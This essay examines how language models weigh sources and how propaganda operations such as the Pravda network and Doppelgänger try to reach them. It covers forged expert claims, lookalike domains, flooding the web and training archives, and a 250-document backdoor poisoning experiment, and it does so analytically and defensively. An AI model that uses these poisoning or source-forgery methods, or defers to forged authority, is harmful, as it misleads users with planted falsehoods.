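For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could measure how the advice changed the probabilities behind its answers to the reading questions. When wrong advice was attributed to nine experts, the log-odds of the answer they recommended rose by 7.97 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2,900. The multiplier was about 40 for nine language models and about 10 for nine friends. The advice in the experiment contained no information, so the correct multiplier was 1. The model could not detect this, and agreement among nine real experts would be strong evidence.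 The weakness is that the model gave a typed sentence about experts the weight that real experts would deserve.

Newer models have the same weakness, but its severity varies widely. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested four of them on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Each model answered each question first without help, then again with one added sentence attributing a particular wrong option to some source. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly switched to that option.

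Across the four models, "A subject expert chose option X" made them switch answers 41.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% for "Most people who saw this question chose option X". Other versions attributed the wrong option to a source that was correct 20% or 90% of the time.

| Model | "Subject expert" | "Most people" | "Correct 20% of the time" | "Correct 90% of the time" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 58.6% |
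| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 9.6% |

Gemma responded most to the stated accuracy. That would be sensible if the number came from a real record, but in this experiment anyone could have typed it. GPT-5.4 barely responded to it and was the hardest to mislead, but a model that ignores accuracy figures would also gain little from true ones.

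Some of this deference was reasonable. The models answered only about half the questions correctly without help, and their accuracy rose to 85% when the supposed expert chose the right option. Some of the correct answers they gave up were probably guesses. The researchers did not measure how often an irrelevant sentence would have led a model to the same wrong option, so the smallest percentages may be partly noise. They also turned off extended reasoning where they could, and a model that reasons first might check the evidence for the claim.

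The weak effect of "most people" is consistent with the result when two accounts appear above one table. In both cases, the prompt indicates that several people agree but does not repeat their text. Comparing the two directly on the same models would be a better test.

A web page may gain some credibility with a model just by being retrieved. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on two sets of questions, attributing claims either to the user or to a document. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. Training raw models to be assistants strengthened this tendency. In the Llama family, the influence of users relative to documents fell from 1.19 to 0.85. On average, the models accepted a correct claim 78–90% of the time when their own answer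 was wrong, but kept their own correct answer only 31–41% of the time when given a false claim.

### Real outlets and human ratings

Models also have strong preferences among real publishers, which appear in their training data. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlet names, asking which story had the higher journalistic standards. It included similar tests with academic journals and online shops. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to agree with one another.

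Some of these preferences made sense. On average, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Other results were harder to justify. Models could respond differently to an outlet's age depending on whether the text gave its founding year or its age in years. Some models favoured sources with more followers, while others favoured sources with fewer. All the models had favoured larger followings in the experiment with invented sources, so the effect of follower count may depend on the task or the choice of models.

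The researchers also used real articles about 3,855 news events, with three articles per event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlet names between the articles noticeably changed which articles the models selected. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the skew, and sometimes made it worse.

A forger has to imitate a form of the name that the model recognises. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the label was the organisation's name, but only 53% when the label was its account name, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that adversaries could exploit a model's inconsistency in matching names to organisations.

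A model can favour well-known outlets without distinguishing reliable ones from unreliable ones. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a news outlet had given another figure and recorded how far the model's answer moved. They used 132 real outlets, whose reliability scores combined several sets of human ratings.

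An outlet's reliability was almost unrelated to how far the answers moved. The correlation was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with the outlet's popularity was higher but still tiny, at 0.07. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that improved their answers, but no better at favouring reliable outlets. GPT-5 scored 0.032 for favouring reliable outlets, and the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.026.

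Part of the problem is that models rate outlets more accurately than they weigh them when answering. When the researchers asked models to rate each outlet first, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the human scores. The models then shifted their answers more for outlets they had rated highly, with a correlation of 0.46. But these shifts still had a correlation of only 0.09 with the human scores. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the models both rate outlets inaccurately and make too little use of their own ratings.

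*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) found that larger models more often declined to rate an outlet's credibility for lack of information, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Declining is the better response for an obscure site, since the model would have little evidence for a confident rating. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organisations that rate news sites, and found that the models associated credibility with particular features of language. To the extent that a rating depends on wording, an adversary can influence it by rewriting the text.

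Khan and colleagues found strong preferences and Ashkinaze and colleagues found near-zero correlations, but they gave models different tasks. Khan's team made models choose between named outlets side by side, while Ashkinaze's team presented one outlet at a time, against an answer the model had already given. A source's name may matter most when a model has to choose between competing pages and has little else to distinguish them.

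### Search agents on the live web

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of choice with real search results. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, searched for products, hotels and scholarly papers and selected from up to ten results at a time. The researchers checked how many of the user's requirements each result met and rotated the results so that each appeared in every position.

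Every model favoured some websites and avoided others. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the model typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so 2% of the time. When the model neither favoured nor avoided the sites, it did so 19% of the time.

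These items could have differed in ways the requirements did not capture, so the researchers also swapped the displayed sources without changing the text. GPT-5.6 Luna then chose the same product 27 points more often under a favoured site's label than under an avoided one's. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the difference was 38.5 points. For scholarly papers, it was about 14 points in both models. Source labels therefore still affect the choices of models from 2026, although choosing a product is not the same as believing a claim.

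In a further test, the researchers hid the sources, then restored them in stages. The web address alone produced most of the effect. In a typical search system, the software supplies the address, so an adversary can't forge it just by typing a different name into the page.

Sources mattered more when the results lacked information the user had asked for. If a shopping page gave no price, for example, a model might treat a favoured shop as cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products weakened the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that the web address was unrelated to price changed almost nothing.

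Training can create such preferences. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three small models on 5,000 choices between products, always rewarding them for choosing the better product. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the examples, the models later chose that shop 70–75% of the time even when both products were equally good. When each shop had the better product half the time, the models developed no preference. A source that earns such an advantage honestly could keep it after its quality drops, until developers retrain the model.

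## The Pravda network and the volume of publication

Language models tend to favour repeated text, and publishing the same text many times is cheap. The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda, had published more than 15 million articles by October 2026. Researchers disagree about how far these articles have changed chatbots' answers, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions they ask the chatbots.

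### Automated copying

VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. It identified the administrator as TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. TigerWeb's owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, is a web developer who once worked for a company that built websites for the Russian-backed Crimean government. The Czech news site Centrum.cz reports that he began registering the network's domains after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The EU sanctioned him and TigerWeb in July 2025.

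Software collects posts from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and republishes them on sites aimed at particular countries. The sites produce no original content. *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, a 2025 analysis by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, found that articles appeared around the clock and that the same material recurred in many languages, probably translated by AI. The news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti were the sources of 136,000 and 99,000 articles respectively, and a single French-language Telegram channel was the source of 53,600.

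The usual figure for the network's size, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is extrapolated from a sample. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, found that the sampled sites published an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours and scaled this up to a year. CheckFirst has since collected the articles and removed likely duplicates. Its *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) gives a total of 15,046,455 articles by 28 October 2026, from 88 websites in 47 languages. Of these, 6.8 million date from 2025 and 5.2 million from 2026, which leaves about 3 million for the 19 months from June 2023 to the end of 2024. The estimate for 2024 was therefore too high, unless it included sites or duplicates that CheckFirst leaves out. The network has grown since then, and in October 2026 it was publishing about 18,000 articles a day despite the sanctions.

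Few people read the network's sites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate of 955 visitors a month for one of the English-language sites, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster's RT.com. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the network publishes text in bulk so that large language models will learn or retrieve it, a tactic the project called LLM grooming. Low readership is only weak evidence of that purpose, because a contractor paid per article would also publish a great deal that nobody read.

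### The cost of an article

NewsGuard calls the network well-funded but gives no budget, and TigerWeb has published no accounts, so the estimate below uses assumed prices, which are meant to be on the high side. It assumes that a commercial language model translates all 18,000 articles published each day, or 540,000 a month, reading and writing a total of about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per article.

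| Item | Assumption | Cost per month | Cost per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2,000 tokens at $1 per million | $1,080 | 0.2 cents |
| Hosting | 88 sites at $100 each | $8,800 | 1.6 cents |
| Staff | Five people at $3,000 each | $15,000 | 2.8 cents |
| Total | | $24,880 | 4.6 cents |

At this price, a year of publishing costs about $300,000. Even if every assumption were ten times too low, an article would cost less than 50 cents. Staff and servers cost about the same regardless of how much the network publishes, so each additional article adds only the 0.2 cents for translation. A stronger model at $10 per million tokens could write an original article for about 2 cents.

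An independently reported article costs about 1,600 times as much as a translated copy. A journalist on the same $3,000 a month who finishes two articles every working day produces about 40 a month, at $75 each. Spence's model requires the opposite cost difference, so a reader who judges credibility by the number of pages favours whoever copies most cheaply.

These sums cover publication only. The operator does not control whether a search index or a training collection includes the pages.

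### Two audits in spring 2025

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 34% of 450 answers, debunked them in 48% and done neither in 18%. Its analysts asked each chatbot about 15 claims in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request meant to produce misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

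The 33% figure is a poor measure of the network's own influence. The network copies its claims from other outlets, so a chatbot could have found them elsewhere. Links to the network's false stories appeared in 56 answers, or 12%. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim and added only a warning to be cautious. It gave no separate rates for the three kinds of question, so readers can't tell how many of the failures followed a neutral question.

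In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts and its coding scheme, using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it. On 22 April 2025 they ran their own audit from Manchester and Bern, putting 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They used four separate sessions of each chatbot in each city, which gave 416 answers.

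Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Just four of those 34 used the Pravda link to support the claim. Most of the others cautioned that the claim was unverified or tied it to disinformation, but about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one warned that the site itself spread disinformation. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, and they clustered by type of question.

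| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major outlets had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims found in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The audit collected 416 answers, but three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same result each time they were asked the same question, so most of the repeated answers added little information. The audit is effectively a test of 13 questions on four chatbots. It also included none of NewsGuard's requests for misinformation and took place almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, by which time developers may have dealt with some of the claims. The lower rates therefore don't show that NewsGuard miscounted, only that its 33% figure doesn't apply to plain questions about well-known claims.

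### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, which are questions that few reliable pages address. Researchers first used the idea to study search engines. A propaganda site has to outrank established outlets in searches about a well-covered event, but it is the best match available when no reliable source has written about the subject. In that case, a chatbot that searches the web before it answers will receive the propaganda page and may cite it, even if its training data contained no propaganda.

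An invented event creates a data void because journalists seldom report that something did not happen. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, gives the example of a fictitious Danish F-16 pilot. Newspapers had no reason to write about him until the story had spread, so early searches for his name would have returned mainly material from the people who invented him.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that the network did not change models' general view of the war, because its sites turned up only in answers about narrow claims that closely matched Pravda stories. If the influence were broader, they argue, the sites should have turned up in answers to all kinds of questions. This is reasonable evidence about retrieval but not about what a model learned in training, since a model can repeat a claim from memory without citing anything. Only 5% of answers supported the false claims,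 which is better evidence about training.

Grooming and data voids are also less opposed than the study's title implies, because an adversary can fill a data void on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network does this, since it copies whatever its sources publish instead of concentrating on neglected subjects. But at 18,000 articles a day, indiscriminate copying will still cover many neglected subjects. Volume can therefore help the network even without repetition. One page about each of fifty obscure villages may appear in more chatbot answers than fifty pages about the capital, which would all compete with Reuters coverage.

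### How the questions change the rate

Later studies, which counted different things, have reported rates from 7% to 71%. The German public broadcaster NDR analysed the network's German site in 2026 and found that chatbots cited the network on two of 30 questions, according to Centrum.cz. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages and counted how many of the 300 answers cited any source linked to the Russian state. A memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) counted a much wider category, "state-aligned propaganda", which included Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency. Its questions covered Ukraine, Gaza and Taiwan, and each ended with an instruction to cite sources.

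For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index questioned Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about data voids, subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets ignored. Researchers assessed 128 answers from each model on contested or false claims.

| Study | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDR | 30 questions | Citing the Pravda network | 7% of questions |
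| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions on known false claims | Citing the Pravda network | 8% of answers |
| Maristany de las Casas | Neutral questions on Ukraine | Citing any Russian state-linked source | 11% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Requests for pro-Russian evidence | Citing any Russian state-linked source | 24% |
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, some with manipulative prompts | Repeating the claim | 34% |
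| FDD | Three international conflicts | Citing any "state-aligned propaganda" | 57% |
| GDI | Subjects chosen as data voids | Repeating the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% and 71% |

The studies differ in their chatbots, dates, definitions and questions, so the table alone can't show which of these explains the differences in citation rates. Comparisons within a single study are more useful because the chatbots and counting rules stay the same. Maristany de las Casas found that the citation rate was more than twice as high for requests for pro-Russian evidence as for neutral questions. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, the share of answers citing the network rose from zero to one in eight as the questions became more specific.

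GDI's 70% is an estimate of what two models do once a user has reached a data void, not of how often users reach one. It also covers answers of very different quality. Asked whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true. Those are about 20% and 34% of all their answers, which is still high for a user trying to find out whether a claim is true.

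GDI's results also concern Kremlin-aligned sources in general. Claude's answer about Volnoye relied on the state outlets TASS and Sputnik and did not need a copy from the Pravda network. Maristany de las Casas found only two links to the network in all 300 answers.

That small number matters for an estimate in the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, which puts "Russian-influenced" answers in the EU at 504,060 a month. The calculation starts with the number of people in each country who use chatbots for news and assumes that each makes one visit a month. It then uses Google Trends to estimate what share of visits concern Ukraine, multiplies by the average number of prompts per visit, and takes 18% of the result, because 18% of the answers that Maristany de las Casas collected cited Russian state-linked sources.

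The American Sunlight Project calls this figure conservative because people who get news from chatbots probably visit more than once a month. Other steps in the estimate may make it too high. Google Trends compares search terms with one another, so Ukraine's apparent share of interest depends on which other terms are included. Two-thirds of the questions behind the 18% figure were slanted or malicious, and the figure counts any answer that cited a Russian source, even if the answer disputed that source.

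Dividing 504,060 by 18% gives about 2.8 million Ukraine-related answers a month. At the 11% rate for neutral questions, about 308,000 of them would cite a Russian state-linked source. If the two Pravda links came from two different answers, the rate for the network is 2 in 300, or fewer than 19,000 answers a month. That last figure rests on two observations and could easily be several times too high or too low, but the headline estimate clearly does not measure the Pravda network's reach.

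### From web archive to training data

Propaganda is harder to remove from a trained model than from a search index. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit from April 2026, looked for the network's pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use to train models. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site makes its pages easier to collect by publishing a full list of them for crawlers to follow.

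The audit does not establish DFRLab's conclusion that this much propaganda will almost certainly skew future models on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, and developers filter the archive before they use it. DFRLab also could not test whether a model had memorised the Pravda articles, because it used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the articles existed.

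It tested older propaganda instead, by giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether it could continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. So the number of archived pages did not predict whether the model had memorised the material. A model that can recite an article also does not necessarily endorse it when a user asks about the subject.

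Some sites fail earlier, when Common Crawl archives their pages. Many pages in Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites, load their text with a script that Common Crawl's software does not run, so the archive contains only empty copies of them. DFRLab suggests that whether a site's text reaches training data often depends on such accidents.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Reports on the Pravda network often cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to compromise a model, but the experiment did not test whether that many documents can get information into a model. Centrum.cz, for instance, describes it as showing that 250 documents are enough to do this in a model of any size, which would be alarming with 15 million articles in circulation.

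In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. To create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger does, they added documents to the training text that each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random word fragments. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

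The number of documents mattered, regardless of their share of the training data. This was surprising because earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, and larger models train on more of it. The finding weakens the argument that the Pravda articles in Common Crawl can be dismissed because they are a tiny fraction of the archive.

But planting a backdoor differs from changing a model's beliefs. The trigger did not appear in ordinary documents, so the clean training text didn't teach the model a different response to it. A false claim about Ukraine competes with every accurate article on the same subject, and more clean data usually means more of those articles. The experiment also measured whether a model broke down after a special phrase, whereas an adversary who wants to change beliefs needs the model to give a coherent false answer to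 an ordinary question whose wording the adversary can't predict.

Souly and colleagues tested what they describe as a narrow subset of backdoors. They did not check whether the gibberish attack survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

The experiment may be more relevant to data voids. If 250 articles describe an invented pilot and no other document mentions him, his name is somewhat like a trigger, because no accurate text competes with the articles. Nobody has yet shown that 250 propaganda articles would make a model describe him as real. An experiment could test this by varying how many accurate articles the training data also contains.

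### Blocking the sites

Developers can refuse to use the network's pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. Applying such a list takes little work and removes every article on a blocked site, however many there are. The network can respond by adding new domains, as NewsGuard points out, so someone has to keep the list up to date.

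Blocking the sites that copy a claim may not keep the claim out of a chatbot's answers. GDI repeated some of its questions to Claude with a list of 191 excluded sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, too small a difference to show that the list raised or lowered agreement. Other pages presumably carried the same claims.

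Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, measured how much propaganda a list of sites can catch. They collected search results in nine languages in January 2024, and trained coders judged whether each of 2,183 pages supported a recurring Russian narrative, such as the claim that sanctions mainly harm Europe. A combined list of known propaganda sites flagged only 35% of the supporting pages, and only 43% of the pages it flagged supported a narrative. Most of the supporting pages it missed were on mainstream news, government or similar sites. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions had rebounded on Europe.

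This is a severe test, because a newspaper column that shares an argument with the Kremlin is not a forgery, and no list of hostile sites should include *taz*. The low precision is a more serious problem, since blocking the listed sites would also remove many pages that did not support the narratives. GPT-5.4, reading the pages in English translation, found 69% of the supporting pages with 73% precision. It did better than the list but still made many mistakes, partly because a page can discuss a narrative without endorsing it.

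### Copies and independent origins

Deduplication software compares documents and keeps one copy of those that are identical or nearly so, without needing a list of suspect sources. Meta, for example, deduplicates its training data, according to DFRLab. This works well against exact copies, but software that compares wording will keep French and German versions of the same TASS report as separate documents. An adversary can also have a language model reword each copy, which costs a fraction of a cent by the estimate above. To catch these versions, the software has to compare claims instead of wording, but then it risks discarding genuine confirmation, since two reporters who witness the same event will also make the same claims.

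The strength of a claim repeated across many pages depends on how many of the pages rest on separate knowledge of the event. Suppose that *n* pages make a claim but trace back to only *k* origins, each of which errs independently and has a likelihood ratio of *r*. Together the pages have a ratio of *r*ᵏ, regardless of *n*. With *r* = 3, twenty pages from two origins have a ratio of 9, but a reader who took all twenty as independent would use 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. More pages are stronger evidence only if they come from more origins, and a reader cannot tell whether they do by counting pages. A hundred reputable newspapers that print the same agency report also have only one origin, so the problem extends beyond propaganda.

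Articles in the Pravda network are unusually easy to trace because they name the channel or agency they came from. Software could group all the articles that credit the same Telegram channel, whatever their language, and count the group once. An adversary could defeat this method with no extra effort by leaving out the credits.

A model that receives a few pages with no record of their origins therefore has to guess whether they are independent. Counting unexplained agreement as a single source is the safer error. It leaves the model too cautious when two reports really are independent, but counting twenty copies as independent makes it almost certain of a claim that one Telegram channel made.

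## Doppelgänger's copied newspapers and the price of a domain name

Since 2022, the Russian operation Doppelgänger has borrowed the names of newspapers that readers already trust, unlike the Pravda network, another Russian operation, which relies on volume and publishes under names few readers know. Doppelgänger registers web addresses similar to those of outlets such as *Der Spiegel*, *Le Monde* and the *Washington Post*, and copies their pages. On 4 September 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 of the operation's domains. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent's statement, records the very small sums the operators paid for some of their addresses.

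### Copies that search engines rarely saw

According to the affidavit, the Moscow companies Social Design Agency (SDA) and Structura made the copies under the direction of the Russian presidential administration. A page at washingtonpost.pm had the newspaper's layout, logo and slogan, a real reporter's name and photograph, and links to the genuine site. Only the articles on such pages were false, and they typically argued for ending support for Ukraine. VIGINUM, the French agency that exposed the Pravda network, found that the copies reused the newspapers' own page code, so they probably took little work to build.

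Only about half of the seized domains imitated real outlets, according to CircleID's *A DNS Investigation of the 32 Doppelganger Websites*. The rest belonged to brands the operation had invented, such as 50 States of Lie and Reliable Recent News (RRN), the operation's central site.

Search engines generally did not index the copied newspapers. The front page of washingtonpost.pm was blank or showed an error message. Readers arrived through links to individual articles, which fake social media accounts posted in comments and the operators promoted with advertisements. Some links, such as those to fox-news.in, opened the false site for American readers and showed others a blank page, according to DFRLab's *the Russian influence operations targeting the 2024 US elections* (2024). A chatbot that depends on a search index would therefore seldom have retrieved a copy.

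DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) instead describes an operation that tries to make its copies rank well in searches. Its most concrete evidence is an account named "seoadmin" on a current RRN site, which suggests work on the central site more than on the copies. RRN's pages reached Common Crawl, but the Llama model in DFRLab's earlier audit could not reproduce them.

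### Reading an address from the right

The most general part of a web address is on the right. In www.justice.gov, the suffix is .gov, the registered name is "justice", and "www" is a subdomain, a subdivision that the owner of justice.gov can create at will. Whoever registers the name and suffix together controls the address. The *Washington Post* owns washingtonpost.com, but this doesn't give it control over washingtonpost.pm, which is a separate registration.

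People tend to look for the familiar name and pay less attention to what follows it. Most of Doppelgänger's lookalike addresses kept the name and changed the suffix, often to one that suits a news site, such as .media or .today. Others altered a letter, as in blld.live for the German tabloid *Bild*. DomainTools lists 48 of the operation's addresses, twelve of which imitate *Bild*. The lookalike theguardian-com.com contains the *Guardian*'s whole address with a hyphen in place of the dot. It is a .com address with the registered name "theguardian-com", which anyone could have bought.

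Forgers can also swap a Latin letter for a Cyrillic or Greek one that looks the same, as DomainTools' *How Russian Disinformation Campaigns Exploit Domain Registrars and AI* explains. A person may not see the difference, but software that compares the characters themselves will distinguish them.

Newspapers cannot easily buy every lookalike domain, and a forger needs only one that is still available. There were 1,591 domain suffixes in July 2024. If all of them were open to the public at $10 a year, a newspaper would spend about $16,000 annually to hold its exact name under every suffix, not counting misspellings.

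### What an address costs

The wholesale price of a .com address rose to $10.97 a year on 1 November 2026, according to Domain Name Wire's *VeriSign announces price increase* (2026). Many other suffixes cost less for the first year and more afterwards.

| Address | Price |
|---|---|
| Any .com, wholesale | $10.97 a year |
| vip-news.org (Doppelgänger) | $7.66 |
| rrn.media (Doppelgänger) | $42.90 |
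| Three invented Doppelgänger brands, first year | $4.83 each |
| The same three brands, on renewal | $29.83 each |
| Any .gov | Free, but only to verified US government bodies |

The first-year figure for the three brands comes from a $53.12 payment that included $38.64 for a website service. Renewal cost about six times as much as the first year, so it was cheaper to abandon a name and buy another. That may help explain why the operators generally leased their lookalike domains for one year. The domains were also a minor expense compared with the articles, since SDA held at least 27 translation invoices worth thousands of dollars.

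In a study of domain names used for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money), nearly half were on sale for $2 or less. A hundred at that price cost at most $200, compared with about $1,100 for a hundred .com names at wholesale. Some sellers offer a further discount for large orders.

A .gov address is free but much harder for an adversary to obtain. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the suffix and checks the identity of everyone who applies, according to its *Eligibility for .gov domains*. Until April 2021 an address also cost $400 a year, which many local governments considered too much, according to GovFresh's *The federal government is giving away free .gov domains* (2021). In *A new day for .gov* (2021), CISA said it dropped the fee partly to make impersonation less credible.

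That reasoning is sound because the .gov fee did little to keep out impostors, who were ineligible anyway, but it kept out small towns. While many real towns used .com or .org, a fake town website on a .com address did not stand out. As more towns adopt .gov, not having it makes a supposed American government site more suspect. Eligibility checks also protect .edu, for accredited American colleges, and .bank, for verified banks.

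### Price, automation and malicious registrations

The phishing study is *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a project coordinated by ICANN, which oversees the domain name system. The researchers collected addresses that three phishing blocklists reported between August 2023 and January 2024. To exclude legitimate websites that criminals had broken into, they kept only addresses that were less than 90 days old when reported and were then disabled by a registrar, which sells addresses to the public, or a registry, which runs a suffix. They matched 14,474 such addresses with the prices and services on offer on the day of registration.

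They then counted the malicious addresses for 1,066 combinations of registrar and suffix, and fitted a model in which

expected number = exp(*β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …),

where each *x* is a feature such as the price. Raising a feature by one unit multiplies the expected number by e^*β*. For promotional discounts, *β* was 0.40 per dollar, and e^0.40 is about 1.49, so each extra dollar of discount went with 49% more malicious addresses.

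| Feature of the registrar or suffix | Associated change in malicious addresses |
|---|---|
| Price lower by $1 | +7% |
| Discount larger by $1 | +49% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Software can open accounts or register addresses | +401% |
| Accepts cryptocurrency | +30% |
| Checks email or phone before purchase | −70% |
| Restricts who may register | −63% |
| Free website certificate | −81% |

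The 49% is the estimate for discounts, although the study's abstract presents it as the result of each dollar off the registration fee. The estimate for the price itself is about 7% per dollar, which compounds. A suffix that costs $2 instead of $11 would be expected to have e^(0.07 × 9), or about 1.9 times, as many malicious addresses.

None of these figures proves a cause. Phishers have no obvious reason to avoid free certificates, and only 235 of the malicious registrations could have come with one, so the 81% drop probably reflects other qualities of the few registrars that offered them. Similar differences between registrars could inflate the fivefold figure for automation. Even if higher prices do deter abuse, they may only move it elsewhere. Nosyk and colleagues cite an earlier study in which spammers switched to other suffixes after the registry for the Chinese suffix .cn raised its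 minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and tightened its requirements for buyers.

Comparing malicious addresses with honest ones is more useful to a reader trying to judge a page. Nosyk and colleagues did this using about 15,400 harmless registrations from the same period. Each extra dollar of discount raised the odds that an address was malicious by only 1.3%, while restrictions on who may register lowered them by 19%. The ordinary price made no detectable difference, because honest buyers like cheap addresses too. The restrictions covered a wide range of rules, many of them presumably looser than CISA's identity check, so the 19% figure can't be used to estimate the value of .gov. Phishers also need new addresses constantly, whereas propagandists who want a site to last for years have less reason to care about saving a dollar.

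Few registrars check the name a customer requests. The researchers tried to order domain names containing "facebook-login-page" and "office365-my-account", stopping before payment, and only two registrars refused. Another registrar recommended facebook-login-page.company for "a secure and official login page for Facebook users".

### What seizure adds to the cost

Seizing a domain raises the cost of forgery by whatever the operator loses with the address. Doppelgänger had already lost many addresses. Of the roughly 90 leased under four false identities, most had stopped working by September 2024, because a registrar or registry had shut them down or nobody had renewed them.

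Within a day of the seizure, the operation had twelve replacement sites, according to DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024). The sites kept their old names but used new suffixes such as .cc and .so. At the prices in the table, twelve addresses cost between $58 and $515. The operators moved old articles to the new sites, which a month later were publishing at the same rate as before. In the forging condition, *p* was 1 because the seizure had already happened, but *L* was at most a few hundred dollars and some staff time.

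A new address does not bring back the audience, however. Links to the old one stop working, and the replacement starts with no age or reputation, which is why some adversaries buy old addresses instead. DFRLab found no sign that people were sharing the replacement sites widely, and X had suspended many of the accounts attached to them. Blocking by social media companies may have hurt the operation more than the seizure did. In one document, the SDA responded to the blocking with a plan to post 60,000 comments a month in France and Germany, which would require continuing labour.

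Other people can also use an abandoned or lost address against its former owner. In July 2024 the operators appear to have lost control of rrn.world, RRN's original address. Unknown people renamed the site Rotten Reliable News and used it to publish information about Doppelgänger's methods, much of which was accurate, according to the FBI agent.

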